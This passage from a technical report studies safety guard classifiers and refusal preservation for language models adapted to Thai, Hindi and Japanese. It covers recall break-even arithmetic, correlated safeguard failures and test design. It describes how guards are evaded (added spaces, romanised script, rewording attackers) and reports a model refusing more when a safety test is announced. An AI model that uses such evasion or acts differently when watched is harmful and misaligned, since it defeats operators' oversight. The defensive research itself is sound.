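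Tasawong and colleagues found that inserting extra spaces into harmful texts lowered the scores from every guard they tested. Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B's scores fell steadily as the number of spaces grew, while SEA-Guard's stayed high. Thai is normally written without spaces between words, so tests of a Thai guard should include messages in which users add them for emphasis or to avoid detection.

The operator can test for these weaknesses by having native speakers write each prompt in the ways people type it, which for Hindi means in Devanagari, in Latin letters and mixed with English. This includes the harmless prompts, because a guard may flag text just for being written in an unfamiliar way, as HaloGuard's early version did with Chinese. If recall drops only for the romanised prompts, the operator can convert romanised messages to Devanagari before they reach the guard, then repeat the test with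 that conversion.

### A selection procedure

1. Coverage: List the languages and scripts that users type, and whether the guard must check prompts, answers or both. Drop guards that cannot do the job. For Thai, the published results favour SEA-Guard, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, with Llama Guard 3 8B as a candidate if its threshold can be lowered. For Tamil, SEA-Guard, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 8B are reasonable choices. For Hindi and most other Indic languages, begin with IndicGuard and Qwen3Guard, and for Japanese with Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. HaloGuard 1.0 can join the shortlist for prompts in any of these languages that it covers.
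2. Native-written test: Have native speakers write harmful and harmless messages on the subjects of the service, including mixed and romanised text. The harmful ones should include requests that the parent model refuses and the adapted model answers. With 210 harmful prompts, a recall of 76% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so small differences between guards on a set of that size mean little. Use a translated benchmark only to drop guards that fail badly.
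3. Threshold: Decide how many harmless messages the guard may block, set each guard's threshold to match, and compare recall at that rate. If a guard gives only a label, look for a setting that exposes the probability behind it.
4. Licence: Read the terms for the guard, for the model it is built on, and for any test data. Tasawong and colleagues announced that they would release SEA-Guard under a licence that requires anyone who shares a modified version to use the same terms. IndicGuard and SEA-Guard-12B also start from Gemma 3, so Google's conditions apply to them. The taboo part of *SEA-SafeguardBench* contains text from GPT-4o, which may limit its use in companies.
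5. Size: Choose the smallest guard that passes in every language the service needs. Typhoon2-Safety takes about 1.1 gigabytes of memory as published, compared with about 8 for a 4B guard. Shrinking a guard can cost far more in one language than in another. On the translated general prompts, the 0.5B version of PolyGuard scored 7 points of F1 below the 8B version in Thai and 28 points below it in Tamil.

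## Testing the adapted model and the guard together

Published recall figures for guards come from tests on harmful texts that people or other models wrote. An operator needs to know what share of the adapted model's own harmful answers the guard catches, which can be quite different. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that guards' F1 scores varied considerably depending on which model wrote the answers, probably in part because some guards were trained on a single model's answers. Guards trained on answers from several models handled the variety better.

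Models also differ in how completely they answer harmful requests. When Mondal and colleagues tried to persuade models to answer such requests in Indian languages, Sarvam-M usually gave a full answer if it didn't refuse. Llama 3.1 8B often gave a partial one, and 24.6% of its Punjabi answers contained usable but incomplete harmful help. A guard may miss partial answers more often than full ones, so it could protect one model better than another even if both have the same attack success rate.

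### The break-even rule

Let *a* be the adapted model's attack success rate without a guard, *p* the parent's, and *m* the share of the adapted model's harmful answers that the guard lets through. A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model writes it and the guard misses it, so the attack success rate with the guard is *a* × *m*. The guard brings this down to the parent's level if

a × m ≤ p, or m ≤ p ÷ a

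Suppose the parent gives harmful answers to 4% of harmful prompts and the adapted model to 16%. For the adapted model and guard together to match the parent's rate, the guard can miss at most 4 ÷ 16, or 25%, of the adapted model's harmful answers, so it needs a recall of at least 75%. With a recall of 60%, the attack success rate would be 6.4%, still above the parent's.

The rule also works for an input filter, but *m* is then the filter's miss rate on the prompts that this model answers harmfully. Catching a prompt that the model would have refused anyway doesn't lower the attack success rate.

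In the Japanese single-prompt tests, Qwen2.5 Bakeneko 32B gave harmful answers to 20.2% of prompts, compared with 8.3% for its parent. A guard would have to catch at least 59% of Bakeneko's harmful answers to bring its rate down to the parent's. The Swallow model gave fewer harmful answers than its own parent in the same tests, so it does not need a guard to match that parent.

A test often yields too few harmful answers to measure *m* precisely. With 500 harmful prompts and an attack success rate of 16%, the model gives only 80 harmful answers. If the guard catches 64 of them, its measured recall is 80%, but the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the true recall could be below the required 75%. The estimates of *a* and *p* also have margins of error.

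### The nearest published test

No published test appears to compare an adapted Japanese, Thai or Indic model with and without a guard. Ukarapol and colleagues compared adapted models with their parents but used no guard, while both Pipatanakul and colleagues and Tasawong and colleagues tested their guards on labelled texts. *MIPIAD* (2026) describes a test of a complete system, with a defence around seven models, in English and Bangla, but it covers prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a text take control of a model, rather than harmful requests from users.

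The closest test used a parent model, Llama 3 405B. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta measured how many of the model's harmful answers remained when Llama Guard 3 was added as an input filter, an output filter or both. The table shows the share of harmful answers each arrangement removed.

| Language | Input filter | Output filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76% | 75% | 86% |
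| Hindi | 54% | 54% | 71% |
| Thai | 43% | 39% | 51% |

Llama Guard 3 did much better when Meta tested it separately from the model. In English, its recall on labelled answers was 93.1%, but as an output filter it removed only 75% of the model's harmful answers. Its recall across other languages was 80.5%, but as a filter it removed only 54% of harmful answers in Hindi and 39% in Thai. The comparison isn't exact, because the labelled answers may have been easier than the model's own. But an operator who put 93.1% into the break-even rule would conclude that the guard could make up for an attack success rate more than 14 times the parent's, whereas 75% gives a limit of four times.

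If both filters worked equally well around an adapted model, they could make up for an attack success rate 7.1 times the parent's in English, 3.4 times in Hindi and 2.0 times in Thai. An adapted model with a 16% attack success rate would drop to 2.2% in English, 4.6% in Hindi and 7.8% in Thai. If the parent's rate were 4% in each language, the guarded model would be below it in English, slightly above it in Hindi and well above it in Thai.

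These estimates may be too pessimistic for a model that has lost refusals. Llama 3 405B refused the requests it recognised as harmful, so the guard received only answers to the harmful requests that the model had missed. An adapted model that rarely refuses also answers blatantly harmful requests, and a guard should catch those answers more easily. Suppose that, out of 1,000 harmful prompts, the parent answers 40 harmfully and the guard misses 20 of these answers. The adapted model gives harmful answers to the same 40 prompts and to 120 more that the parent refused. If the guard misses 20 answers in the first group and 12 in the second, 32 harmful answers get through, fewer than the 40 from the parent without a guard. The guard's recall is 50% on the parent's answers and 80% on the adapted model's.

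Adaptation could also make the guard's task harder, because the adapted model may write fluently about Thai subjects that the parent knew little about and that the guard doesn't recognise as harmful. Finding out which effect is larger requires testing the guard on the adapted model's own answers.

An overall recall figure can also hide low recall for some kinds of harm. In English, the two filters together removed all of Llama 3's harmful answers about elections but only 62% of those about suicide and self-harm and 59% of those about child sexual exploitation. An operator should apply the break-even rule separately to the most serious kinds of harm.

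### How many harmless requests the guard blocks

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful. A guard with a false positive rate of 2% blocks 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless requests, and one with a rate of 21.5% blocks 21,285.

The adapted model from the break-even example would give harmful answers to 160 of the 1,000 harmful requests, and a guard with a recall of 75% would stop 120 of those answers. At the lower false positive rate, the service would block about 17 harmless requests for each harmful answer it stopped. At the higher rate, it would block about 177.

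These figures are illustrations, because benchmark rates come from deliberately difficult examples. The 21.5% is SEA-Guard-4B's false positive rate on translated Thai answers. The same guard flagged only 5 of 210 harmless prompts written natively in Thai, a rate that would block about 2,400 of 99,000 requests. Questions about phone bills may be even easier to classify correctly. The attack success rates of 4% and 16% also represent benchmark results, and real harmful requests may be easier or harder for the model to refuse.

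Meta's test suggests that the position of the guard greatly affects the share of harmless requests that go unanswered. The next table shows how much each arrangement increased that share, relative to Llama 3 405B without a guard.

| Language | Input filter | Output filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +95% | +25% | +102% |
| Hindi | +60% | +14% | +62% |
| Thai | +37% | +8% | +39% |

In Hindi, each filter removed 54% of harmful answers, but the input filter caused more than four times as many additional false refusals as the output filter. In Thai, adding the input filter to the output filter increased the share of harmful answers removed from 39% to 51%, but the increase in false refusals grew from 8% to 39%. These increases are relative to the false refusal rate of the model alone, so if the model had refused 5% of harmless English requests, using both filters would have raised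 this to about 10%. An operator who can tolerate few false refusals could start with an output filter and add an input filter only if the attack success rate is still too high.

The parent also refuses some harmless requests, and an adapted model that has lost refusals may refuse fewer of them. This leaves some room for the guard's mistakes. If the adapted model refuses a share *f* of harmless requests and the guard blocks a share *g* of the rest, the total is

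f + (1 − f) × g

If the parent model refuses 5% of harmless requests and the adapted model refuses 1%, the guard can block up to 4% of the remaining harmless requests before the combined system rejects more of them than the parent did.

### When two safeguards miss the same things

Engineers often combine imperfect safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), adding layers reduces the probability of failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion, but only if the layers fail independently.

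Two filters that each miss 25% of harmful items would miss 25% × 25%, or 6.25%, together if their errors were independent. If some items are difficult for both, they miss more. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. For miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated. If each filter misses 25% of items, a correlation of 0.4 raises the joint miss rate from 6.25% to 13.75%. At a correlation of 1, both filters miss the same items, so the second adds nothing.

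Meta's results show this effect. The table gives the share of Llama 3's harmful answers that remained with each filter alone and with both.

| Language | Input filter alone | Output filter alone | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24% | 25% | 6% | 14% |
| Hindi | 46% | 46% | 21% | 29% |
| Thai | 57% | 61% | 35% | 49% |

These figures imply correlations of about 0.4 in English, 0.3 in Hindi and 0.6 in Thai. Some correlation is unsurprising because Llama Guard 3 filtered both the requests and the answers. If it doesn't recognize a Thai slang word in the request, it may not recognize the same word in the answer.

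The adapted model can also fail to refuse the same prompts that the guard misses. Suppose the model has an attack success rate of 16%, and an input filter misses 25% of all harmful prompts. If the failures are independent, the combined attack success rate is 4%. With a correlation of only 0.2, it is 7.2%, because the filter then misses 45% of the prompts that the model answers harmfully. Operators therefore need to check for this overlap before using an input filter's miss rate on all harmful prompts in the break-even rule.

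A guard fine-tuned from the same model family as the adapted model could make such overlap more likely, since both may have learned from the same text and lack the same knowledge of Thai or Hindi. Developers can easily pair related models by accident, because Meta made Llama Guard 3 from Llama 3 8B, and Tasawong and colleagues made the 4B and 8B versions of SEA-Guard from Qwen-SEA-LION models. Typhoon2-Safety comes from mDeBERTa, so it is not from the same family as the Llama and Qwen models behind Typhoon 2.

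There is little direct evidence that the guard's model family matters. Meta tested only its own guard, so its results can't show whether a guard from another family would have made different mistakes. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied systems that check the actions of AI agents, such as commands to delete a database. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Judges from different vendors were not clearly more independent than judges from the same vendor. A set of fixed text-matching rules made errors that were nearly independent of the judges' errors, but the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions on a subject they weren't designed for.

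Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on English prompts that an automated attacker had optimised. Much of the correlation between the safeguards came from the requests. After accounting for how readily the unprotected model complied with each request, the average correlation between the safeguards, excluding the guard classifier, fell by 71%. The guard classifier blocked nearly everything, so its correlations with the others are not very informative.

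The evidence therefore seems to favor difficult requests over a shared model family as the explanation for shared failures, although neither study tested an adapted model with guards from different families. Researchers could do this with two guards that have similar recall on a separate test, one from the adapted model's family and one from another. If a shared family is a problem, the guard from the same family should miss more of the adapted model's harmful answers. Without such a test, operators can't assume that a guard from another developer will fail on different requests.

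### Test data that the guard may have seen

ThaiSafetyBench can be used to test a Thai model together with Typhoon2-Safety, but it is not a clean test of the guard, which may have been trained on some of the prompts. The benchmark took 19.2% of its prompts from safety data that the Typhoon team had used for Typhoon 2. The guard was probably trained on the same data, because the Typhoon 2 paper describes no other Thai safety data. The guard's training topics also match several of the benchmark's categories, including the monarchy, border disputes and Covid-19.

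Suppose the guard flags 98% of the roughly 375 prompts from this source but only 70% of the other 1,579. Its overall recall would be 75%, which appears to meet the break-even requirement. But it would miss 30% of new prompts, so the attack success rate on them would be 4.8% instead of 4%, even if the guard's errors were independent of the model's. Testers should remove the shared prompts or at least report their results separately.

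The Thai Topic benchmark, which accounts for much of Typhoon2-Safety's published lead, is even closer to the guard's training data. Pipatanakul and colleagues used a language model to generate texts on 23 sensitive topics, and another step of the same process rated each text's harmfulness from 1 to 10. The team counted texts rated above 5 as harmful and set aside 20% of the texts on each topic for testing. The guard's high score therefore mainly shows how well it reproduces these automatic ratings on similar texts.

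The Thai texts were machine-translated from some of the English ones. If the team split each language into training and test sets separately, the English version of a Thai test item could have been in the training data. Anyone building a new test should keep all versions of a text in the same set.

### A test with four arms

To answer the main question, a test needs to compare the parent and adapted models, each with and without the guard, on the same harmful and harmless prompts in the target language. The results might look like this for 1,000 prompts of each kind, using the earlier example and a guard that blocks 2% of the harmless requests each model answers.

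| Arm | Harmful answers that reach the user | Harmless requests refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 40 | 50 |
| Parent with guard | 20 | 69 |
| Adapted model | 160 | 10 |
| Adapted model with guard | 32 | 30 |

In this example, the adapted model with its guard lets through 32 harmful answers, while the parent alone lets through 40, so the guard makes up for the lost refusals. The guarded model also turns away fewer harmless requests than the parent alone. But when the parent has the guard too, it lets through only 20 harmful answers.

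The test can work as follows:

1. Prompts: The testers choose harmful and harmless prompts in the same way as for measuring lost refusals. They remove anything that appeared in the training data of either model or the guard, as far as they can check.
2. Thresholds: The testers set the guard's threshold on separate prompts and then leave it unchanged.
3. Answers: Each model answers every prompt once, with the same settings and no mention of a test. The testers store these answers and use them both with and without the guard.
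4. Guard labels: The guard labels each prompt and each stored answer. The testers can then calculate the results for an input filter, an output filter and both without generating new answers.
5. Harm labels: A separate judge labels the answers without knowing which model wrote them or what the guard decided. Native speakers check a sample from every arm, including answers that the guard blocked and answers that it let through.
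6. Comparison: The testers compare the arms prompt by prompt and report the results for each language and each serious kind of harm.

Mentioning the test would also distort the break-even calculation. When Garg and colleagues announced a safety evaluation in the prompt, the share of harmful Hindi prompts that Sarvam-M did not refuse fell from 19.6% to 7.5%. If all of those answers were harmful and the parent's attack success rate stayed at 5%, the recall a guard needs to break even would fall from 74% to 33%.

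If the testers generated new answers for each arm instead of reusing stored ones, they could mistake random changes in the answers for effects of the guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that 6.3% of responses changed when they repeated the same prompts, even though the model always chose its most likely next token. Small differences in the calculations can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks higher.

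Stored answers are enough only if the guard simply blocks text. If it triggers a reminder or has the model rewrite its answer, the testers have to run the complete system. Some of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards changed the model's input, and the full set refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from measuring each safeguard separately.

The test needs a judge other than the guard being tested. A guard that also served as the judge would classify every answer it let through as safe, so the measured attack success rate would be zero no matter how many harmful answers reached users. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety test, uses the guard WildGuard as its judge and first translates answers into English because WildGuard is less reliable in other languages. This may work for judging models, but a test of WildGuard as a filter would need another judge.

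Judges may also refuse to label harmful responses. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the main judge declined to assess 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second judge found 167 of those harmful. Counting them as safe would have lowered the attack success rate of most arrangements by 7 to 9 percentage points. People should make the final decision on unclear answers, as they did on refusals in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). That study found Telugu answers that began with a warning but still contained some harmful instructions. A judge could easily mistake such an answer for a refusal.

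Testers should decide beforehand how much higher the rate of harmful answers may be for the protected model (the adapted model with its guard) than for the parent, for example 1 percentage point. A statistically insignificant difference doesn't show that the two are equally safe. In the example, only the protected model gives a harmful answer on 12 prompts, and only the parent does on 20. The difference is −0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1.9 to +0.3, which rules out an increase of 1 point. With only 300 prompts and the same proportions, the interval would extend to about +1.2, and the test would be inconclusive.

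A test with fixed prompts measures protection against people who ask once. Someone who keeps rewording a request may get past a guard that performs well in that test. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard reduced attack success from 74% to 3% against one automated attacker, but another attacker succeeded in 19% of cases with far fewer attempts. An operator who expects determined misuse should run all four arms again with an attacker that rewords its requests.

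For Thai, researchers could run the basic test today with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Typhoon2-8B-Instruct and Typhoon2-Safety, because all three sets of weights are public. They would have to remove any ThaiSafetyBench prompts that came from Typhoon 2's safety data, and might need the developers' help to identify them, but the public part of the benchmark would still provide more than 1,500 harmful prompts. They would also have to add harmless prompts. The two Instruct models would need to produce only a few thousand answers each.

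## What protection remains when users leave the guard out

Results from testing the adapted model and its guard together apply only to people whose requests pass through both. A developer who publishes the weights cannot control how many people use the model with the guard.

### Four kinds of users

Customers of the developer's hosted service reach the model only through the developer's servers. The guard checks every request, and customers can't turn it off. An improved guard protects every customer as soon as the developer installs it. Refusal trained into the model's weights matters least here, although it still stops some harmful answers that the guard would miss.

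A business that downloads both the model and the guard can offer the same protection, but it has to connect them itself. The sample code for SCB 10X's *Typhoon Safety Model* only prints a label and a score for each of four example texts. The business has to write the code that blocks a message and decide what happens when the guard fails. If the business later trains the chat model on its own data, the model's refusals may weaken, but the guard's weights stay the same, which makes the guard the more durable protection.

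Some people download the chat model without ever hearing of the guard, perhaps from the menu of a desktop program or as a converted copy on another site. They get whatever refusal behavior is trained into the model's weights, but the guard does not protect them or the customers of any app they build.

Some people leave the guard out deliberately. Many do so for reasons such as too little memory, slow replies or too many harmless messages being blocked, and refusals trained into the model's weights still protect them. Others want harmful answers and may get around those refusals too.

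In the earlier example with 1,000 harmful prompts, the parent model gave 40 harmful answers and the adapted model gave 160. The guard reduced these to 20 for the parent and 32 for the adapted model. The last column below assumes that the developer restores refusals to the parent's level and also releases the guard.

| User | Harmful answers, refusals lost | Harmful answers, refusals restored |
|---|---|---|
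| Customer of the hosted service | 32 | 20 |
| Customer of a business that installed the guard | 32 | 20 |
| Downloader who never heard of the guard | 160 | 40 |
| Person who omits the guard for convenience | 160 | 40 |
| Person who omits it to get harmful answers | 160 | 40 or more |

Let *s* be the share of all harmful requests that pass through the guard. With refusals lost, the average number of harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests is

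32 × s + 160 × (1 − s) = 160 − 128 × s

This is no higher than the parent's 40 only if *s* is at least 120 ÷ 128, or about 94%. The guard makes up for the lost refusals in the hosted service, but not across all users once more than about 6% of harmful requests go to unguarded copies. That could easily happen, because people who want harmful answers have a reason to choose one.

### The objection that refusal can be removed too

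People with the right skills can also remove most refusals from an open-weight model. One might conclude that refusal trained into the weights is as optional as a guard, so a developer loses nothing by relying on the guard alone.

Neither refusal nor a separate guard will stop people who are determined to misuse the model for long. But refusal doesn't have to be installed, so it protects people who would neither try to defeat it nor add a guard. These may include a small shop that builds a chatbot from a downloaded model, and would include someone in a crisis who asks a model on their own laptop about ways to harm themselves. The difference between the two safeguards depends on how many such people there are, and they probably far outnumber those who would alter the weights.

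Refusal trained into the weights can also hinder legitimate users. For example, a team that reviews reports of online abuse may need a model to summarise threatening messages. The team can switch off a guard or change its threshold much more easily than it can retrain a model that refuses too often. This is a reason to include harmless examples alongside harmful ones when teaching a model to refuse.

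A developer can also publish a start-up script that runs the guard by default. This would help people who use the script, but converted copies usually contain only the chat model's weights.

### What download counts show

In November 2025, the page for Typhoon2-Safety showed 100 downloads in the previous month. This number doesn't show how often people use the guard with the five Typhoon 2 chat models unless it is compared with those models' downloads in the same month, which this report does not have.

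The closest available figure is for a different model family. Swallow-LLM's *Llama3 Swallow* (2024) had 5,126 monthly downloads as of October 2024. This gives an idea of how many downloads an adapted model can get, but the language, date and model popularity differ, so dividing one number by the other would be meaningless. Typhoon2-Safety was also nearly a year old by November 2025, and some users had probably moved on to newer Typhoon models.

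Even if the guard were downloaded as often as the model, the counts wouldn't measure how much it is used. A bank could download the guard once and check a million messages with it, and an automated test could download it every night without protecting any users. Some people download a guard to compare it with others, or use it with an unrelated model. The counts also exclude copies on other sites and inside company networks. A survey of businesses that run Typhoon 2, or a search of public software projects for code that loads both models, would be better evidence.

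According to the guard's page, Hugging Face did not offer the guard through its ready-made online service because the guard had too little activity. Anyone who wanted to use it had to run it themselves or rent a dedicated server.

### Refusal examples and replay

The most direct way to protect people without a guard is to teach the adapted model to refuse in the target language. Suzuki and colleagues' training on AnswerCarefully provides some evidence that this works in Japanese. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a way to produce refusal training data for many languages from templates. The researchers also tested 16 languages left out of training and checked whether the models refused harmless prompts that differed only slightly from harmful ones.

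A cheaper option is to train the adapted model on existing English data. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes a model adapted to Wolof, a West African language, and then trained on 233,804 pairs of better and worse answers covering safety and other subjects. About 98% of the pairs are in English and none are in Wolof, because the aim was to strengthen general assistant behaviour without losing the new language.

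It is unclear how much safety training in English helps in another language. Wang and colleagues' results suggested that refusal can carry over, but *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports much poorer transfer to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most combinations of model and language, harmful prompts produced less than 10% of the internal refusal signal they produced in English. The models seemed to understand the prompts but did not connect them with refusal. Both findings can be true, since Japanese and Thai have far more training text than Twi. For smaller Indic languages, a developer should assume that English examples are not enough until a test shows otherwise.

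A developer who starts from a chat model can also use replay, which mixes safety examples into later training. Alssum and colleagues found that very few examples were needed. In one test, they trained a model on 5,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The attack success rate was 76.7% after ordinary training. With dark experience replay, it was 2.3% using 250 stored safety examples and 3.5% using 50.

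At the same proportions, Typhoon 2's general instruction set of about 400,000 examples would need between 4,000 and 20,000 safety examples, which a small team could manage. Continued pretraining is harder, because 5% of the 65 billion tokens used for Nanda would be 3.25 billion tokens of safety text. Far fewer tokens might be enough, especially if the developer repeated them, but no published test appears to show how many.

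Meta and Alibaba don't publish all the safety data behind their chat models, so a developer can't just replay it. But the developer can send harmful prompts to the parent model and save its refusals. If the parent refuses poorly in Thai, the developer can collect refusals in English and have native speakers translate them.

Another method, learning without forgetting, needs no stored safety examples. It penalises the model when its internal activations on the new data move away from those of the earlier, safer model. In Alssum and colleagues' tests with harmless data, it reduced attack success after mathematics training from 66.0% to 2.7%. In the tests with some harmful data, models trained this way refused at most 3.0% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, far fewer than with dark experience replay. However, the method failed when a fifth of the data was harmful, with attack success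 rising to 55.6%.

Learning without forgetting may be poorly suited to learning a language, because its penalty discourages the changes that continued pretraining is supposed to make in how the model processes Thai text. A developer could apply the penalty only to the English half of the training mixture, though this has not been tested.

### The chat vector

A chat vector can give an adapted base model the behaviour of a chat model without any further training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, subtract the weights of the original base checkpoint from those of the original chat model and add the difference to the model that has had continued pretraining:

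τ = θ_chat − θ_base

θ_new = θ_adapted + τ

Each θ stands for all the weights of a model, and the calculation is done separately for each weight. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the Llama base checkpoint and 0.53 in Llama's chat model, and continued pretraining on Thai changes the base value to 0.46. The chat vector for this weight is 0.53 − 0.50 = 0.03, and adding it to 0.46 gives the new value, 0.49.

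The same result can be written as

θ_new = θ_chat + (θ_adapted − θ_base)

The new model is the parent model plus the changes from continued pretraining. It should keep the parent's refusals if those changes don't interfere much with the ones that produced the refusals, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee this.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 13B after continued pretraining on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They had several versions of the model continue about 2,200 unfinished passages, more than half of them highly toxic, and used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1.

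| Version | Average toxicity |
|---|---|
| Base checkpoint, continued pretraining | 0.16 |
| The same, then instruction tuning | 0.09 |
| Base checkpoint, continued pretraining, chat vector added | 0.07 |
| Chat model, continued pretraining | 0.11 |
| The same, then instruction tuning | 0.08 |

Adding the chat vector after continued pretraining worked better than starting from the chat model and training it on Chinese, as one would expect if continued pretraining overwrites some of the chat model's behaviour. But a model that writes fewer insults may still agree to write a fraud script. Huang and colleagues also report that models with the chat vector declined inappropriate requests in the target language, which is more direct evidence of refusal. A developer adapting a model to Thai or Hindi would still need to measure refusal directly.

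The method needs both the base checkpoint and the chat model, so it can't be used with models such as Qwen3 32B, which Alibaba released without its base checkpoint. The models must also have the same structure. If a developer adds Hindi tokens to the vocabulary, as the Nanda team did, or adds new layers, those additions have no counterpart in the chat vector.

Comparing the Llama 3 Swallow chat models, which include a chat vector, with versions built without it would show how much of Meta's refusal behaviour the vector carries over.

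### Merging and Typhoon 2 70B

Merging combines the weights of two or more finished models. In the simplest form, each new weight is an average, such as 0.4 times the original model's weight plus 0.6 times the adapted model's. The Wolof model's developers used these proportions after instruction tuning. When they also trained on preferred answers, they gave the original, instruction-tuned and preference-trained models a third each.

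*Merge and Conquer* (2026) goes further by replacing continued pretraining of the chat model with merging. The researchers merged base models specialised in Basque, Galician, Catalan or Spanish with models that already followed instructions. The merged models handled the languages much better and still followed instructions, though the researchers warn that merging can partly damage instruction following.

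Pipatanakul and colleagues used merging for the largest Typhoon 2 model. They combined their own instruction-tuned 70B model with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using Llama 3.1 70B as the common base. The recipe works as follows:

1. For each weight, the program calculates how far Typhoon and Meta's chat model have each moved from the base.
2. It keeps all of Typhoon's changes but only a random 20% of those in Meta's chat model. It multiplies the ones it keeps by five, so that their average effect stays the same.
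3. In the early layers of the network, it adds 0.6 times Typhoon's change and 0.4 times the change from Meta's model to the base.
4. In the later layers, the share from Meta's model falls to zero, and the weights come from Typhoon alone.

Suppose a weight in an early layer is 1.00 in the base, 1.10 in Typhoon and 1.05 in Meta's chat model. If the program keeps the change from Meta's model, it multiplies that change by five, from 0.05 to 0.25, and the merged weight is 1.00 + 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 1.16. If it drops the change, the merged weight is 1.06. The average over many such weights is 1.08.

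The merge therefore adds something like a chat vector from Llama 3.3, at 40% strength in the early layers and not at all in the last ones. The merged model's score for following Thai instructions rose from 78.4% to 81.5%, and its Thai conversation score from 6.70 to 7.36 out of 10. It also stayed in Thai more consistently at a high temperature. None of these tests measured whether the model refuses harmful requests.

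Better instruction following doesn't show that refusals transferred too. When Huang and colleagues halved the strength of the chat vector in an instruction-tuned Chinese model, its score for following instructions barely changed, from 7.86 to 7.89 out of 10. Instruction tuning had already taught the model that skill, so refusal could have weakened without affecting the score.

Pipatanakul and colleagues merged only the 70B model. At two bytes per weight, it needs about 140 gigabytes of memory, so people who run a model at home are more likely to choose the 8B version or a smaller one. Users of those smaller models don't benefit from any refusals that the merge restored.

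Studies have found that merging models can either restore or damage safety. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), cites work in which merging reversed safety loss from fine-tuning. *AlignMerge* (2025) cites a study in which common merging recipes produced highly unsafe models from models that were each safe. Alssum and colleagues found a partial benefit with a method that keeps the larger of two changes to each weight, one from safety training and one from the new task. It reduced attack success after mathematics training to 16.0%, a much worse result than that of the replay methods. After programming training, attack success was 9.3%, but the model solved only 14.6% of the test problems, compared with 20.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

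*BYOL* (2026), a project that adapts models to languages with little text, also used merging. Its researchers found that merging helped preserve the original model's behaviour on bias and toxicity in English, but doubted it could ensure safety in other languages. They suggested building guards for single languages or small language families. Such guards would help hosted services, but people who download only the chat model would still depend on its refusals.

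### Building safety into pretraining

Refusals learned in a short final stage of training can be easy to overwrite, so some researchers put safety material into pretraining, hoping it will last longer. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this with English models of 1.7 billion parameters in *Safety Pretraining*. They used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages as educational text, turn the worst pages into conversations with refusals, and write articles explaining why such requests are harmful.

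All the models then received ordinary safety training and gave few harmful answers afterwards. They began to differ when the researchers fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics problems.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals also added | 25.1% |
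| With moral education also added | 20.0% |

Removing unsafe text from the corpus made the loss of refusal slightly worse, so developers can't assume that filtering harmful pages out of Thai or Hindi training data will preserve refusal.

Maini and colleagues reduced the rate further, to 8.4%, by also marking harmful passages with a warning tag during pretraining and then using a decoding method that avoids continuations likely to lead to the tag. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, note that the tags help much less without this decoding method. People who download the model may not use it, so the approach has some of the same weakness as a separate guard.

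Li and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by teaching the model to check its own text. They split the pretraining text into passages of up to about 100 words, labelled each one with a small version of Qwen3Guard, and inserted the label after the passage. The trained model writes similar labels as it answers and stops when it writes "unsafe". Part of the guard's judgement is thus stored in the chat model's weights.

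After harmless fine-tuning, the model's attack success rate was 0% if the provider had added about 30 safety examples to the fine-tuning data and used a special prompt format that starts the self-check. When Li and colleagues removed both measures, as an independent user might, the rate rose to 20.75%. Under deliberate attempts to make the model unsafe, removing them raised the rate from 7% to 79.5%. The method therefore gives more protection when downloaders leave the model unchanged than when they train it further.

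Pretraining a model from scratch is too expensive for most groups that adapt models. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, looked for a way to transfer the benefit of safety pretraining to existing base models. In their method, the existing model (the student) writes an answer, and Maini and colleagues' safety-pretrained model (the teacher) assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each step. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student also trains on ordinary instructions to preserve its other abilities.

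The table gives average attack success rates on four English test sets, before and after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems.

| Student | Ordinary safety training | Transferred safety |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 2.6% → 14.2% | 0.2% → 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.6% → 18.7% | 1.7% → 11.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% → 16.7% | 0.4% → 11.9% |

The transfer worked best for SmolLM2, which has the same architecture and tokenizer as the teacher. The gain for the Llama models was smaller, and on one of the four test sets the 8B model did worse after fine-tuning than with ordinary safety training (18% against 15%). The teacher rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%, but it was a much weaker model, averaging 27.4% on tests of general ability against 54.5% for the Llama 3 8B student.

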